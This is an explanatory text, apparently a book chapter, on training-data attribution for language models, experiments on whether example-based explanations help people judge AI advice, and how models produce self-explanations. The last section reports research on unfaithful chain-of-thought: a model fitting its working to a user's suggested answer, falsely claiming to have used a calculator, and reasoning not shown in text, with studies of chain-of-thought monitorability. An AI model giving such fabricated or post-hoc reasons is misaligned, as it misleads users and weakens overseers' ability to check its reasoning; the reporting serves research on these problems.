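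Leave-one-out retraining is an unreliable standard for large models. Training involves chance, for example in the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly. Removing one document among millions can easily have a smaller effect than that.

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained model. For each version, they record the loss on the training example and the loss on the output. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the training example supported the output. Their method predicts the results of retraining experiments as well as the best Hessian-based methods, or better. But sampling around a large network is difficult, and there is little theory on how to choose settings such as how far the samples may stray from the original model.

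### Approximations for language models

Even with damping, H is too large to write out for a language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, H would have ten million billion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three shortcuts that differ in how they estimate curvature. All three compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. They also scale the gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones don't dominate.

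Gradient similarity, or GradSim, ignores curvature by treating H as 1 in every direction. It scores a training example by how closely the example's gradient aligns with the output's gradient. It needs by far the least computation of the three, but it omits the resistance term that mattered so much with the handwritten 7s.

TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It gives less weight to directions in which gradients are commonly large, much as a search engine gives little weight to the word "the". This needs one extra pass over the training data.

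K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) comes closer to the full curvature matrix. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of curvature. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its full block would have some 348 billion entries. K-FAC replaces this block with two 768 by 768 tables, which have about 1.2 million entries in total. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This reduction depends on assuming that inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, and Kreer and colleagues note that no amount of data removes the resulting error.

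EK-FAC corrects K-FAC by keeping the directions it finds but measuring the curvature along each of them again, in another pass over the data. In a small comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues found that the two versions ranked sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, and they used plain K-FAC for their main tests.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) first applied these methods to large language models, using EK-FAC. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found that surface features of the text affected the scores more than meaning did, although the most influential passages were more abstract in larger models. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis and colleagues, 2025) applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues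 report that documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Computing time also depends on the model, and gradient-based attribution is much faster with the prototype-based PRISM models.

### Matching text instead

Searching the training data for text that resembles the output takes much less computation. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the document's length. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses overlapping text to trace a model's outputs back to trillions of training tokens.

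Text matching of this kind doesn't use the model's internals, so two models that had learned different things from the same data would get the same list of documents for the same output. The list is good evidence that similar text was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether that text affected the output. Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which BM25 text matching was better than TrackStar's influence estimates at finding passages that state a given fact. If text matching finds the relevant passage more often than a computationally intensive estimate of influence, either the estimate is poor or the passage mattered less than one would think. Finding out which is true requires an experiment that changes the training data.

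### Removing the evidence and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues ran such an experiment with language models of the GPT-2 type, a 2019 design, on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then trained one model on the full data and another on what remained. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since those answers evidently depended on the removed sentences. Then they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten were among the removed sentences.

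The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. To isolate the construction, the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. To pass a fact test, a model had to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings. The results for the largest grammar model and the two fact models follow.

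| Removed from training | Accuracy with and without it | Removed sentences in the top ten (best method) | BM25 compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers) | 98% and 91% | 86% (K-FAC) | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" (question word order) | 59% and 45% | At most 51% (K-FAC) | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (words that need a negative) | 86% and 54% | At most 51% (K-FAC) | Lower |
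| "The boy hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | 75% and 50% | 30% (K-FAC) | 100% |
| Facts, from openly licensed text | 19% and 15% | At most 35% (TrackStar) | Lower |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 21% and 17% | At most 26% (TrackStar) | Lower |

GradSim was consistently the weakest of the three, so the curvature term is worth including. BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns is probably due more to the test than to the method, because the two sentences in each pair differ by only one pronoun. Comparing their word overlap therefore amounts to searching for that pronoun, which the removed sentences contained.

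The methods also benefited from comparing a right sentence with a wrong one, which ordinary users usually can't do because they have only the answer they want explained. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers, question word order and facts, but it was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative.

The results for facts need more caution. Removing the sentences that state the facts lowered the models' scores by only three or four percentage points. Most known facts stayed known, and just 52 in one corpus and 261 in the other became unknown. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten most influential sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, 19 per cent mentioned both halves of the fact, such as France and Paris, and 66 per cent mentioned only one. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23."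 The researchers attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text.

### When the "wrong" sentences matter

A low score on this test does not necessarily mean that a method failed. For "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC often ranked sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" highly. These sentences lack a reflexive pronoun but show that "the boy" goes with "his". If a model learns partly from such indirect evidence, it is reasonable to count them among its influences.

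To test this directly, Dai and colleagues trained five models of about 67 million parameters on some 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical constructions. For each construction, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, then retrained the models from the same starting parameters.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 constructions in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing the influential sentences for one construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points and on the others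 by a median of 0.3, so they were not simply good training material in general.

This is the best evidence here that influence scores pick out text that shapes a model's behaviour. The scores also identified sentences that nobody would have thought to search for. But the evidence covers 60,000 sentences at a time in a small model, so it does not show that the top five sentences mattered or that deleting one would have a noticeable effect.

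Asking about a single output may be part of the difficulty. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* (2026) that this pushes scores towards training examples with similar wording, even when the user wants to understand a general tendency such as flattery. They replace the output's gradient with the gradient of a direction inside the network that represents the tendency. In their tests, half of each training set was harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which made models behave badly in other areas too. Filtering out the examples that scored highest by this method reduced the bad behaviour more than filtering by ordinary influence. A simplified version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, was about 20 times faster and nearly as good in many cases. The method suits a developer worried about a model's habits better than it suits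 the doctor, who is asking about one patient.

### How far the methods agree

Methods that measure the same thing should produce similar lists of training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families: those that use gradients, including influence functions; those that compare the model's own internal states; those that use embeddings from a separate model; and those that count overlapping words. They trained seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each and scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

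Methods from different families agreed little. Gradient and embedding methods, for instance, produced almost uncorrelated rankings of the documents. In an easier test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same family. Among pairs from different families, only those matching word overlap with embeddings exceeded 65 per cent. The pattern varied little across base models and datasets.

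The results are less clear within the gradient family. Influence functions and plain gradient similarity predicted each other's choices between two documents well, yet their full rankings had a negligible correlation. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the curvature correction changes the scores but preserves information about which document matters more. The agreement may instead come from how their test works. It fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a method that put every pair in the wrong order would get a perfect score. Such a reversal would matter to a user because it could make a document that supported the answer appear to oppose it.

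Schoenegger and Roth examined 60 pairs of lists by hand and saw some reasons for the disagreement. BM25 often matched documents on instructions and templates that recurred throughout the dataset. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the kind of task or response. Some of their lists combined refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the model's knowledge cut-off date, although the topics are unrelated.

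The study did not remove documents and retrain the model, so its results don't show which family is right. Perhaps none is wrong, since training on a document, resembling it and sharing its words are different relations. But then two tools could show a user unrelated sets of documents under the same heading, "training examples behind this answer".

### Choosing a handful to show

A ranking can cover millions of documents, but a person will read only a few, so someone has to choose which ones to show. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives two reasons why the top-ranked documents may be poor choices. They are often outliers, unusual or mislabelled items that have a large effect on the model as a whole and turn up for many different queries. They are also often redundant. If the five most influential documents are near-copies, the reader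 learns little from the last four.

Schoenegger and Roth devised a score called selection relevance to compare ways of choosing documents. It measures how well a weighted average of the chosen documents' gradients, with no negative weights, can reproduce the gradient of the output. A score of 0 decibels means the average does no better than a gradient of zero, and each 10 decibels lower means ten times the squared error.

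They tried this on three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, with 1,000 outputs to explain and about 87,000 training documents to choose from. With ten documents chosen by DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions, the average scores were:

| How the ten documents were chosen | Selection relevance |
|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 dB |
| Most helpful (removal would raise the loss most) | −21.5 dB |
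| Most influential, adjusted for coverage | −20.7 to −19.5 dB |
| At random | −2.6 dB |
| Least influential | −0.1 dB |

LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, gave nearly the same pattern. The top documents by BM25 scored +22.2 decibels, far better than random. With gradient-based scores, the usual rules for choosing examples did much worse than random selection, and the *least* influential documents did best.

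That last result is a reason to distrust the score as well as the selections. Because the weights must add up to one, a mixture cannot shrink gradients that are too large. An error at −22.9 decibels is nearly 200 times the squared size of the output's gradient, which is possible only if the chosen documents have far larger gradients than the output does. That fits the complaint about outliers. Ten documents with tiny gradients would score close to 0 decibels while explaining nothing. However, Schoenegger and Roth tried other constraints in preliminary experiments and saw no substantial change in the final rankings.

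They also checked the score by training each model for one more step on the chosen documents and measuring whether its original output became more probable than after a step on random documents. The correlation with selection relevance was only 0.09 across all selections. It rose to 0.58 among selections above 0 decibels, but this depended on BM25. For both gradient-based methods, the correlation was negative in all three models. The score therefore seems reasonable for judging documents found by text matching, but doubtful for those found by influence.

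Their remedy chooses documents that are influential and also represent the other candidates. It starts from the 100 top-ranked documents and measures how well a chosen set S covers them:

coverage(S) = Σᵢ max over j in S of similarity(i, j)

Each of the 100 documents is covered to the extent that it resembles its closest match in S. If 60 are near-copies, choosing one covers all 60, and choosing a second adds almost nothing. The program picks documents one at a time, weighing the gain in coverage against influence. A setting λ controls the balance, from 0 for influence alone to 1 for coverage alone. In one example, the top five by influence alone contained several documents with very similar prompts. Two of these remained with λ at 0.25, and one with λ at 0.5.

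Removing repetition raised the scores of gradient-based selections by two or three decibels, which still left them far below random choice. It cannot help much if the 100 candidates are poor. It worked better with BM25, raising the score from 22 to 30 decibels. Schoenegger and Roth stress that an explanation can be relevant in their sense without being faithful, and they did not test whether people find the selected documents useful.

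### What "these documents influenced the answer" means

A user who is told that certain training documents shaped an answer first needs to know how the system found them. If it matched text, she can infer that similar text was in the training data. This helps if she suspects the model of copying or wants to trace a claim to a possible source, but it does not establish that the documents influenced the answer. If the system used gradients, she can infer that, by an approximate calculation, giving these documents slightly more weight in training would make the answer slightly more or less probable.

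A user who is shown the most influential training documents for an answer cannot infer that the answer would have been different without them. Suppose fifty documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Deleting any one of them would change almost nothing, so each has a leave-one-out influence close to zero, even though the fifty together may be the reason the model knows the fact. A high influence score also doesn't mean that a document states the answer. In the Wikipedia model, most of the influential sentences for a fact mentioned only half of it. An influential document can also be wrong, and then its influence is a reason to distrust the answer.

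The list may also be incomplete. Researchers often score only a sample of the training data to save computation, and the sample may leave out the document that mattered most. Sindlinger and colleagues, who used a sample, warn that relying on such scores could lead to unfair payments to authors or blame for the wrong source. Schoenegger and Roth, who compared 12 methods, add that someone acting in bad faith could try several and report whichever supports their claim.

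Testing the stronger claim, that certain documents caused a behaviour, requires removing them and retraining the model. A developer can sometimes do this for a small model or a limited round of extra training, using influence scores to help choose which documents to remove. The doctor can't retrain the model, so if the system shows her four past patients, she can only check whether their records look wrong or unlike her patient's, and trust the answer less if they do.

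## Do examples help people judge a model's answer?

A doctor who sees past patients alongside a model's answer may notice that they are a poor match for her own patient. In some experiments, people who saw examples rejected more of a model's wrong answers, but in others they accepted more of them. The results differ partly because researchers define reliance on a model differently.

### Answering before and after the advice

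*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) explains a flaw in the obvious way to test how well people judge a model's answers, which is to count how many right ones they accept and how many wrong ones they reject. The count doesn't show whether the model changed their decisions. A doctor who accepts a right answer may have reached it already, and one who accepts a wrong answer may have been about to make the same mistake. Both would count as relying on the model.

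The paper's solution is a design from older research on advice, called the judge-advisor system. A person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Experimenters can give one group only the advice and another group the advice with examples, and compare how often people change their minds for better or worse. They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, since these don't reveal whom the person relied on. Two ratios summarise the rest:

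relative AI reliance = (cases with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (cases with first answer wrong, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (cases with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (cases with first answer right, advice wrong)

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Low relative AI reliance means that people ignore good advice, while low relative self-reliance means that they rely too much on the AI and give up answers they had right.

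Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients for heart disease, yes or no, before and after seeing a model's answer:

| Her first answer | The model's answer | Patients | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. She ends up right about 79 patients, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the model. If she had accepted every answer, she would have been right about 80, with a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* counts reliance as appropriate only if the person with the advice does better than both the person alone and the model alone. An explanation could help the doctor meet that standard by raising the 12 to 15, for a total of 82.

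People can tell good advice from bad only if the model's mistakes follow some pattern. If the mistakes are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model. There is also still little research on whether the ratios are valid across different domains, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures.

### Experiments in which examples helped

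The most favourable results come from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a small study with unusually detailed data by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023; not the team that built ProtoPNet). Each of the 26 participants did one of two tasks. Half decided from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed from an online biography which of five professions someone had.

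People may be reluctant to follow advice if they have just stated their own answer. Chen and colleagues therefore had everyone answer all 16 cases alone first, then go through them again in a different order with the AI's answers. For eight of the cases, people also saw feature scores for the details or words. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases, each with the model's answer and the true one. They thought aloud as they worked.

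With examples, people were 71 per cent accurate on both incomes and professions, compared with 61 and 60 per cent when they worked alone. With feature scores, they were 61 per cent accurate on incomes and 64 per cent on professions. The model was right in 62.5 per cent of the cases, so people with examples did better than either they or the model did alone. Copying the true answers of the two neighbours would have given 63 per cent on incomes and 60 per cent on professions, so it can't explain this result. With so few participants, the gain on incomes was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the gain on professions was (p = 0.04).

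The two ratios can also be calculated from the counts that Chen and colleagues publish. Relative self-reliance was higher with examples than with feature scores, at 50 against 43 per cent for incomes and 75 against 41 per cent for professions. Relative AI reliance was lower, at 67 against 71 per cent for incomes and 58 against 72 per cent for professions. Examples seem to have made people harder to persuade, whether the advice was good or bad. Neither ratio counts cases where both the person's first answer and the advice were wrong. In those cases, people with examples found the right answer more often than people with feature scores, at 29 against 4 per cent for incomes and 21 against 9 per cent for professions.

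The study can't show that examples are better than no explanation, because no participant saw the advice without an explanation. Most participants were graduates with experience of machine learning, and having to think aloud may have made them more careful than ordinary users.

In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023), 100 people sorted photographs of black birds into four species with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Half of them had the advice alone. The other half also saw labelled photographs, some showing the species the AI had named and others the closest matches from the species it ranked second most likely. Relative self-reliance was 75 per cent with the photographs and 65 per cent without, and relative AI reliance was 66 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

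The clearer result was about how well people learned to identify birds. Everyone took a test of eight pictures before and after the main task. People who had seen examples got 0.63 more pictures right on average the second time, while the others got 0.19 fewer, a significant difference. A further analysis linked learning to higher self-reliance. The examples had true labels, so people could learn from them even when the AI was wrong. But the group with examples also spent longer on the experiment, an average of 12 minutes 36 seconds against 9 minutes, which may account for some of the learning. People who got better at identifying birds also did not necessarily get better at judging the AI.

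Examples can also introduce people to a model before they start using it. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tried this with 16 therapists in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*. The model assessed videos of stroke survivors raising a cup to the mouth, checking, for example, whether they leaned to one side to make up for a weak arm. In one condition, the therapists first explored similar patients and saw how well the model had assessed them. The therapists saw feature scores in both conditions, and half the model's advice was wrong.

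Wrong advice lowered the therapists' F1 scores, which penalise both missed problems and false alarms, by 7 points after the introduction with examples and by 11 points without it. This support for examples is weaker than it looks, because the therapists' unaided scores on those cases were 86 in the condition with examples and 79 in the other, so the two sets of cases may not have been equally hard. In a separate count of right decisions, the conditions were almost equal, at 89.6 and 88.9 per cent. Across all cases, the AI slightly lowered the therapists' scores in both conditions.

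### Experiments in which they misled or made no difference

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ran a larger test with 274 people and used both ratios. For each of 12 photographs of birds, participants identified the bird using a reference picture for each species, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The suggestion was right for 7 of the 12. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the parts of the photograph that most influenced the suggestion, the two training photographs with the closest embeddings, or both.

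| Shown with the suggestion | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlighted features | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw examples gave up more of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. Their relative self-reliance was between 1 and 25 points lower when the two conditions with examples were taken together. The range is wide partly because each person's ratio depended on at most five answers, one for each wrong suggestion. People who saw examples also accepted more good advice, though this was clear only in comparison with people who saw highlighted features. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy was about the same with examples as with no explanation. Casolin and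 colleagues describe the work as exploratory, and they chose their comparisons after seeing the data.

In a second part, the same people guessed what the AI would suggest for four new photographs, using only the explanation. Examples often did well on this test of simulatability. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had chosen, people guessed its suggestion 34 percentage points more often than with highlighted features. When the AI was right but only one example matched its choice, they guessed it 29 points less often than with highlighted features. Casolin and colleagues doubt that the test measured understanding. Someone who sees two photographs of a raven can guess that the AI said "raven" without knowing why.

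*ProtoTEx* (2022), which describes a text classifier built on prototypes, also tested simulatability. Users who saw the classifier's prototypes predicted its output correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent for users who saw random examples. Users learned something about the model from the prototypes, but the result doesn't show whether prototypes help them catch its mistakes.

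Expertise does not reliably protect people from being misled by examples. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2023) studied 136 people with different levels of knowledge about birds, and varied whether the AI's advice and its explanations were correct. Casolin and colleagues report that the experts were more easily misled when the AI named the wrong species and the examples fitted that species well. Examples that contradicted the AI's suggestion were also deceptive. Casolin and colleagues suggest that people may have decided whether to trust the suggestion by quickly seeing if the examples agreed with it, instead of using the examples to check the species.

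Other studies found no effect from examples. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature scores improved reliance but examples made no difference. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight loan applications to accept or reject. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer with its confidence and overall accuracy, and four also saw an explanation. One of those four groups was shown the three most similar past applications, with the differences highlighted. These examples had no measurable effect on people's accuracy, their agreement with the AI or how hard they found the task.

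Cau and Spano had about 48 people in each group, so they could have missed a small effect. They also showed the AI's answer from the start, so their data can't be used to calculate the two ratios. The confidence score may have limited the examples' effect, since high confidence more than tripled the odds that people would agree with the AI. In an earlier stock-trading experiment, which Cau and Spano summarise, people followed the AI more often when it was confident and wrong if they saw examples rather than feature scores or rules.

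### Why the same kind of explanation can expose or support a mistake

Chen and colleagues' counts give the best clue to what separates these results. In 78 decisions, people saw examples beside a wrong answer from the AI. How they fared depended heavily on whether the model had also been wrong about the two neighbours:

| The model's record on the two neighbours | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
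| Wrong about both | 23 | 20 |
| Wrong about one | 22 | 5 |
| Right about both | 33 | 9 |

When the model had got both neighbours wrong, people nearly always overrode it, sometimes abandoning their own first answer too. Most looked for reasons to reject the advice once they noticed the two errors. The errors were also a reliable warning, because in the 130 decisions where the AI's answer was right, it had never got both neighbours wrong. A model tends to treat similar cases alike, so errors on the neighbours are a good reason to expect another.

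Two correctly classified neighbours are much weaker evidence. The AI was right in 93 of the 126 decisions where they appeared, or 74 per cent, which is only modestly better than its 62.5 per cent over all the cases. People seem to have found such neighbours more reassuring than that, because they ended with the wrong answer in 24 of the 33 decisions where the AI was wrong. These are small numbers from an observational comparison, and the cases with bad neighbours may have been easier to correct for other reasons. Still, several participants said that consistent examples were a reason to go along with the AI.

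Pictures have a similar problem, because species that a model confuses often look alike to people too. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the wrong labels that users most often failed to reject. With an AI that classified birds by their nearest neighbours, 21 users accepted "western gull" for a California gull, and 12 accepted "American crow" for a fish crow. In such cases the neighbours probably do resemble the new bird, so the user has no reason to suspect that a different species would match just as well.

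A mismatch is useful only if the user can see it, so what accompanies each example matters. The five experiments with the fullest reports differ in what users saw alongside the examples.

| Study | Share of advice that was right | Shown with each example | How people handled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 62.5% | The model's answer and the true one | Better than with feature scores |
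| Schemmer and colleagues | 50% | The true species | Better than with advice alone, but not significantly |
| Lee and colleagues | 50% | The model's answer and the true one | Somewhat better than without examples |
| Casolin and colleagues | 58% | No label | Worse than with advice alone |
| Cau and Spano | 62.5% | The model's answer | No measurable difference |

Only the three studies that showed the true answers for their examples had favourable results. Casolin and colleagues left out the labels so that examples would carry no more information than highlighted features. That made the comparison fairer but removed the information that people in the study by Chen and colleagues found most useful. In the loan study, people could see what the AI had decided about similar applicants, but not whether those decisions were right.

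Wang and Yin's result also fits. Chen and colleagues report that Wang and Yin used only examples the model had classified correctly, one from the class it predicted for the new case and one from another class. Participants therefore never saw the model fail on a neighbour. Chen and colleagues also suspect that this selection made the examples less similar to the new case, and so harder to reason from.

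The pattern could still be a coincidence. The five studies also differ in their tasks, participants and comparison groups, and none of them varied only the labels. That experiment would be cheap to run, and we would learn more from it than from another comparison of examples with feature scores.

The choice of neighbours matters most for people who don't know the subject. Someone who can't tell two species of gull apart learns little from two more pictures of the species the AI chose. A close match from the other species, as in the black bird experiment, at least shows what the alternative looks like. Several participants in the study by Chen and colleagues asked for something similar, such as pairs of cases with different true answers or a way to change one detail and see whether the AI's answer changed.

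### Expertise, tasks and the accuracy of the AI

People who know little about a subject could gain the most from seeing a model's errors, because they can notice that it was wrong about both neighbours without knowing the subject. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the five people who were least accurate alone improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with examples. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they were still less accurate than the AI.

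People who know more are more likely to start with the right answer, so they can more often be talked out of it. In the study by Casolin and colleagues, examples affected reliance only among the stronger participants. That fits the trouble Morrison and colleagues' experts had with apt examples. The therapists in the stroke study were experts too, but they explored the examples beforehand to learn where the model was strong or weak, and did not see a persuasive match beside each new patient when deciding.

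How much people can learn from an example depends on the task. A similar biography can reveal a clue that the reader had missed. One participant switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" after seeing that an example mentioned the same organisation. People learned fewer new clues from census profiles. A loan application has eleven attributes, so three neighbours add 33 values to read, which may be more than most people will compare carefully for a small bonus.

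Finally, the same behaviour can help with one model and harm with another. Suppose the doctor with 100 patients behaved like the people in the study by Casolin and colleagues. If the model corrects her 20 times and misleads her 10 times, examples would slightly raise the average number of patients she is right about, from 77.1 with advice alone to 77.7. If the model instead corrected her 10 times and misled her 20 times, she would be the better judge, and examples would lower her average from 81.9 to 80.8.

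Experimenters usually make the AI seem less accurate than it is, because they need enough wrong answers to study. The models that Chen and colleagues used were right about 81 and 75 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, and the black bird model 88 per cent, far above the 62.5 and 50 per cent that participants saw. A display that looks harmful under these conditions could improve average results in real use by making people agree with the AI more often, but they would still be poor at spotting its errors.

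### What people prefer

Users' preferences don't reliably show which explanation helps them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 11 people preferred feature scores, 10 preferred examples and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature scores had made better decisions with examples. They liked that the scores guided their attention and let them read faster. Examples took more effort because people had to compare the cases themselves, and that effort may be why the examples helped.

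Preferences also vary with the kind of example and its purpose. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study about a bird identification app, people found whole-image examples intuitive but uninformative. They preferred prototypes that marked matching parts of the bird, even though such matches do not always look alike to people. Lee and colleagues interviewed ten therapists, who ranked examples first for getting to know a model but no higher than feature scores for making a decision. Casolin and colleagues cite another study in which people strongly preferred examples as long as they looked similar to the new case, but such examples are also the most likely to make a wrong answer convincing.

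The loan study found a related gap with counterfactuals, which were altered applications that would have received a different decision. People rated the counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores, but the counterfactuals came closest of all the explanations to improving accuracy. The gain missed the strict threshold Cau and Spano had set.

### From classifiers to language models

All these experiments used models that choose from a short list of answers, and nearly all showed people neighbours or typical members of a class. None tested whether influential examples, which a user can't judge by similarity, help people decide when to accept an answer.

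A chatbot's answer is also harder to fit into either ratio, because it can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. The most useful information in these experiments was the model's record on similar cases, which a list of training documents doesn't include. A web page about chest pain doesn't come with a question, its correct answer and the answer the model would have given. To give the doctor the same warning that helped people judge incomes and professions, a developer would have to collect similar questions with known answers, run the model on them and show her where it went wrong.

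## How does a model produce an explanation of itself?

Chatbots usually give reasons even when nobody asks. If the doctor describes the man with chest pain to a chatbot, she gets a verdict and a paragraph about his ECG in the same reply. How much she can learn about the verdict from the paragraph depends on what the model generated the paragraph from, whether the verdict depended on it, and what kind of text training rewarded.

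### Learning from people's justifications

To build e-SNLI, the dataset that includes the race dog example, Camburu and colleagues showed workers two sentences and the correct label, which records whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The workers highlighted the words they considered essential and used them to write an explanation for the label.

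A model can find the right label in ways that no worker would mention. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and earlier research found that a network could pick the right label 67 per cent of the time from the second sentence alone. No worker would write "contradiction, because the second sentence contains the word 'nobody'", so a model that imitates the workers has no examples of explanations that describe this shortcut.

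Camburu and colleagues tried two ways of connecting the explanation to the answer. In one, a network turned both sentences into a list of numbers, and a classifier used that list to choose a label. A text generator then received the list and the label. The explanation had to fit the label, but the generator received no information about how the classifier had chosen it, and the explanation could not affect that choice. Accuracy was 84 per cent with or without the generator. In a sample of 100 pairs, about 35 per cent of the explanations that came with a correct label were good justifications.

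In the other design, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82 per cent, but up to 64 per cent of the explanations were good, partly because the researchers tuned this system for explanations instead of labels.

Even with this design, it is unclear where the reason came from. People phrase reasons for contradictions differently from reasons for entailments, and a network that read only the workers' reasons recovered the label 97 per cent of the time. The writing network could in principle choose "contradiction" because of the word "nobody" and then produce a reason that suits a contradiction. Camburu and colleagues found some evidence that this would rarely work well. When they trained a generator on the second sentence alone, only about 7 of its 100 explanations were correct,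 although a similar network got 66 of the 100 labels right. A good reason is therefore some evidence that the model used both sentences, but the label may still have come from a cue such as "nobody".

### Reasons written before the answer

A modern language model can write its reasons and its answer with the same network. If the reasons come first, they become part of the input for the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes how current models use this visible reasoning for serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may not fit into a single pass through them. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from there, and the answer then depends on the text.

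But unlike Camburu and colleagues' second network, the model still has the question in its input, so it can get the answer directly from the question and write reasons that don't affect it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They averaged the activity for each answer and found that shifting the activity along the difference between the averages changed the answer. When the shift led to a wrong answer, the model sometimes wrote false premises that supported the answer, and sometimes wrote true premises that the answer didn't follow from.

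In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied individual cases in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and traced which features raised or lowered others as the model produced a word. In one case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the tracing showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get this number. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's written working changed to arrive at the new one.

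For the square root of 0.64, the same model did calculate the root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Both replies look like ordinary step-by-step working. In a third case, which also involved the cosine, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it did not have one.

Asking a model for its reasons before its answer can also change the answer. In an affordable-housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), this changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' choices. The reasons then accompany an answer the model might not otherwise have given. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Visible reasoning may therefore be an incomplete record.

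### Reasons requested after the answer

If the doctor gets a verdict without reasons and then asks why, the model writes its explanation from the question, the verdict and her request, which are enough to produce a convincing reply. The e-SNLI workers had only the same kind of information when they wrote their reasons. Another chatbot could also explain the verdict from a copy of the conversation, even if a coin toss had decided the verdict.

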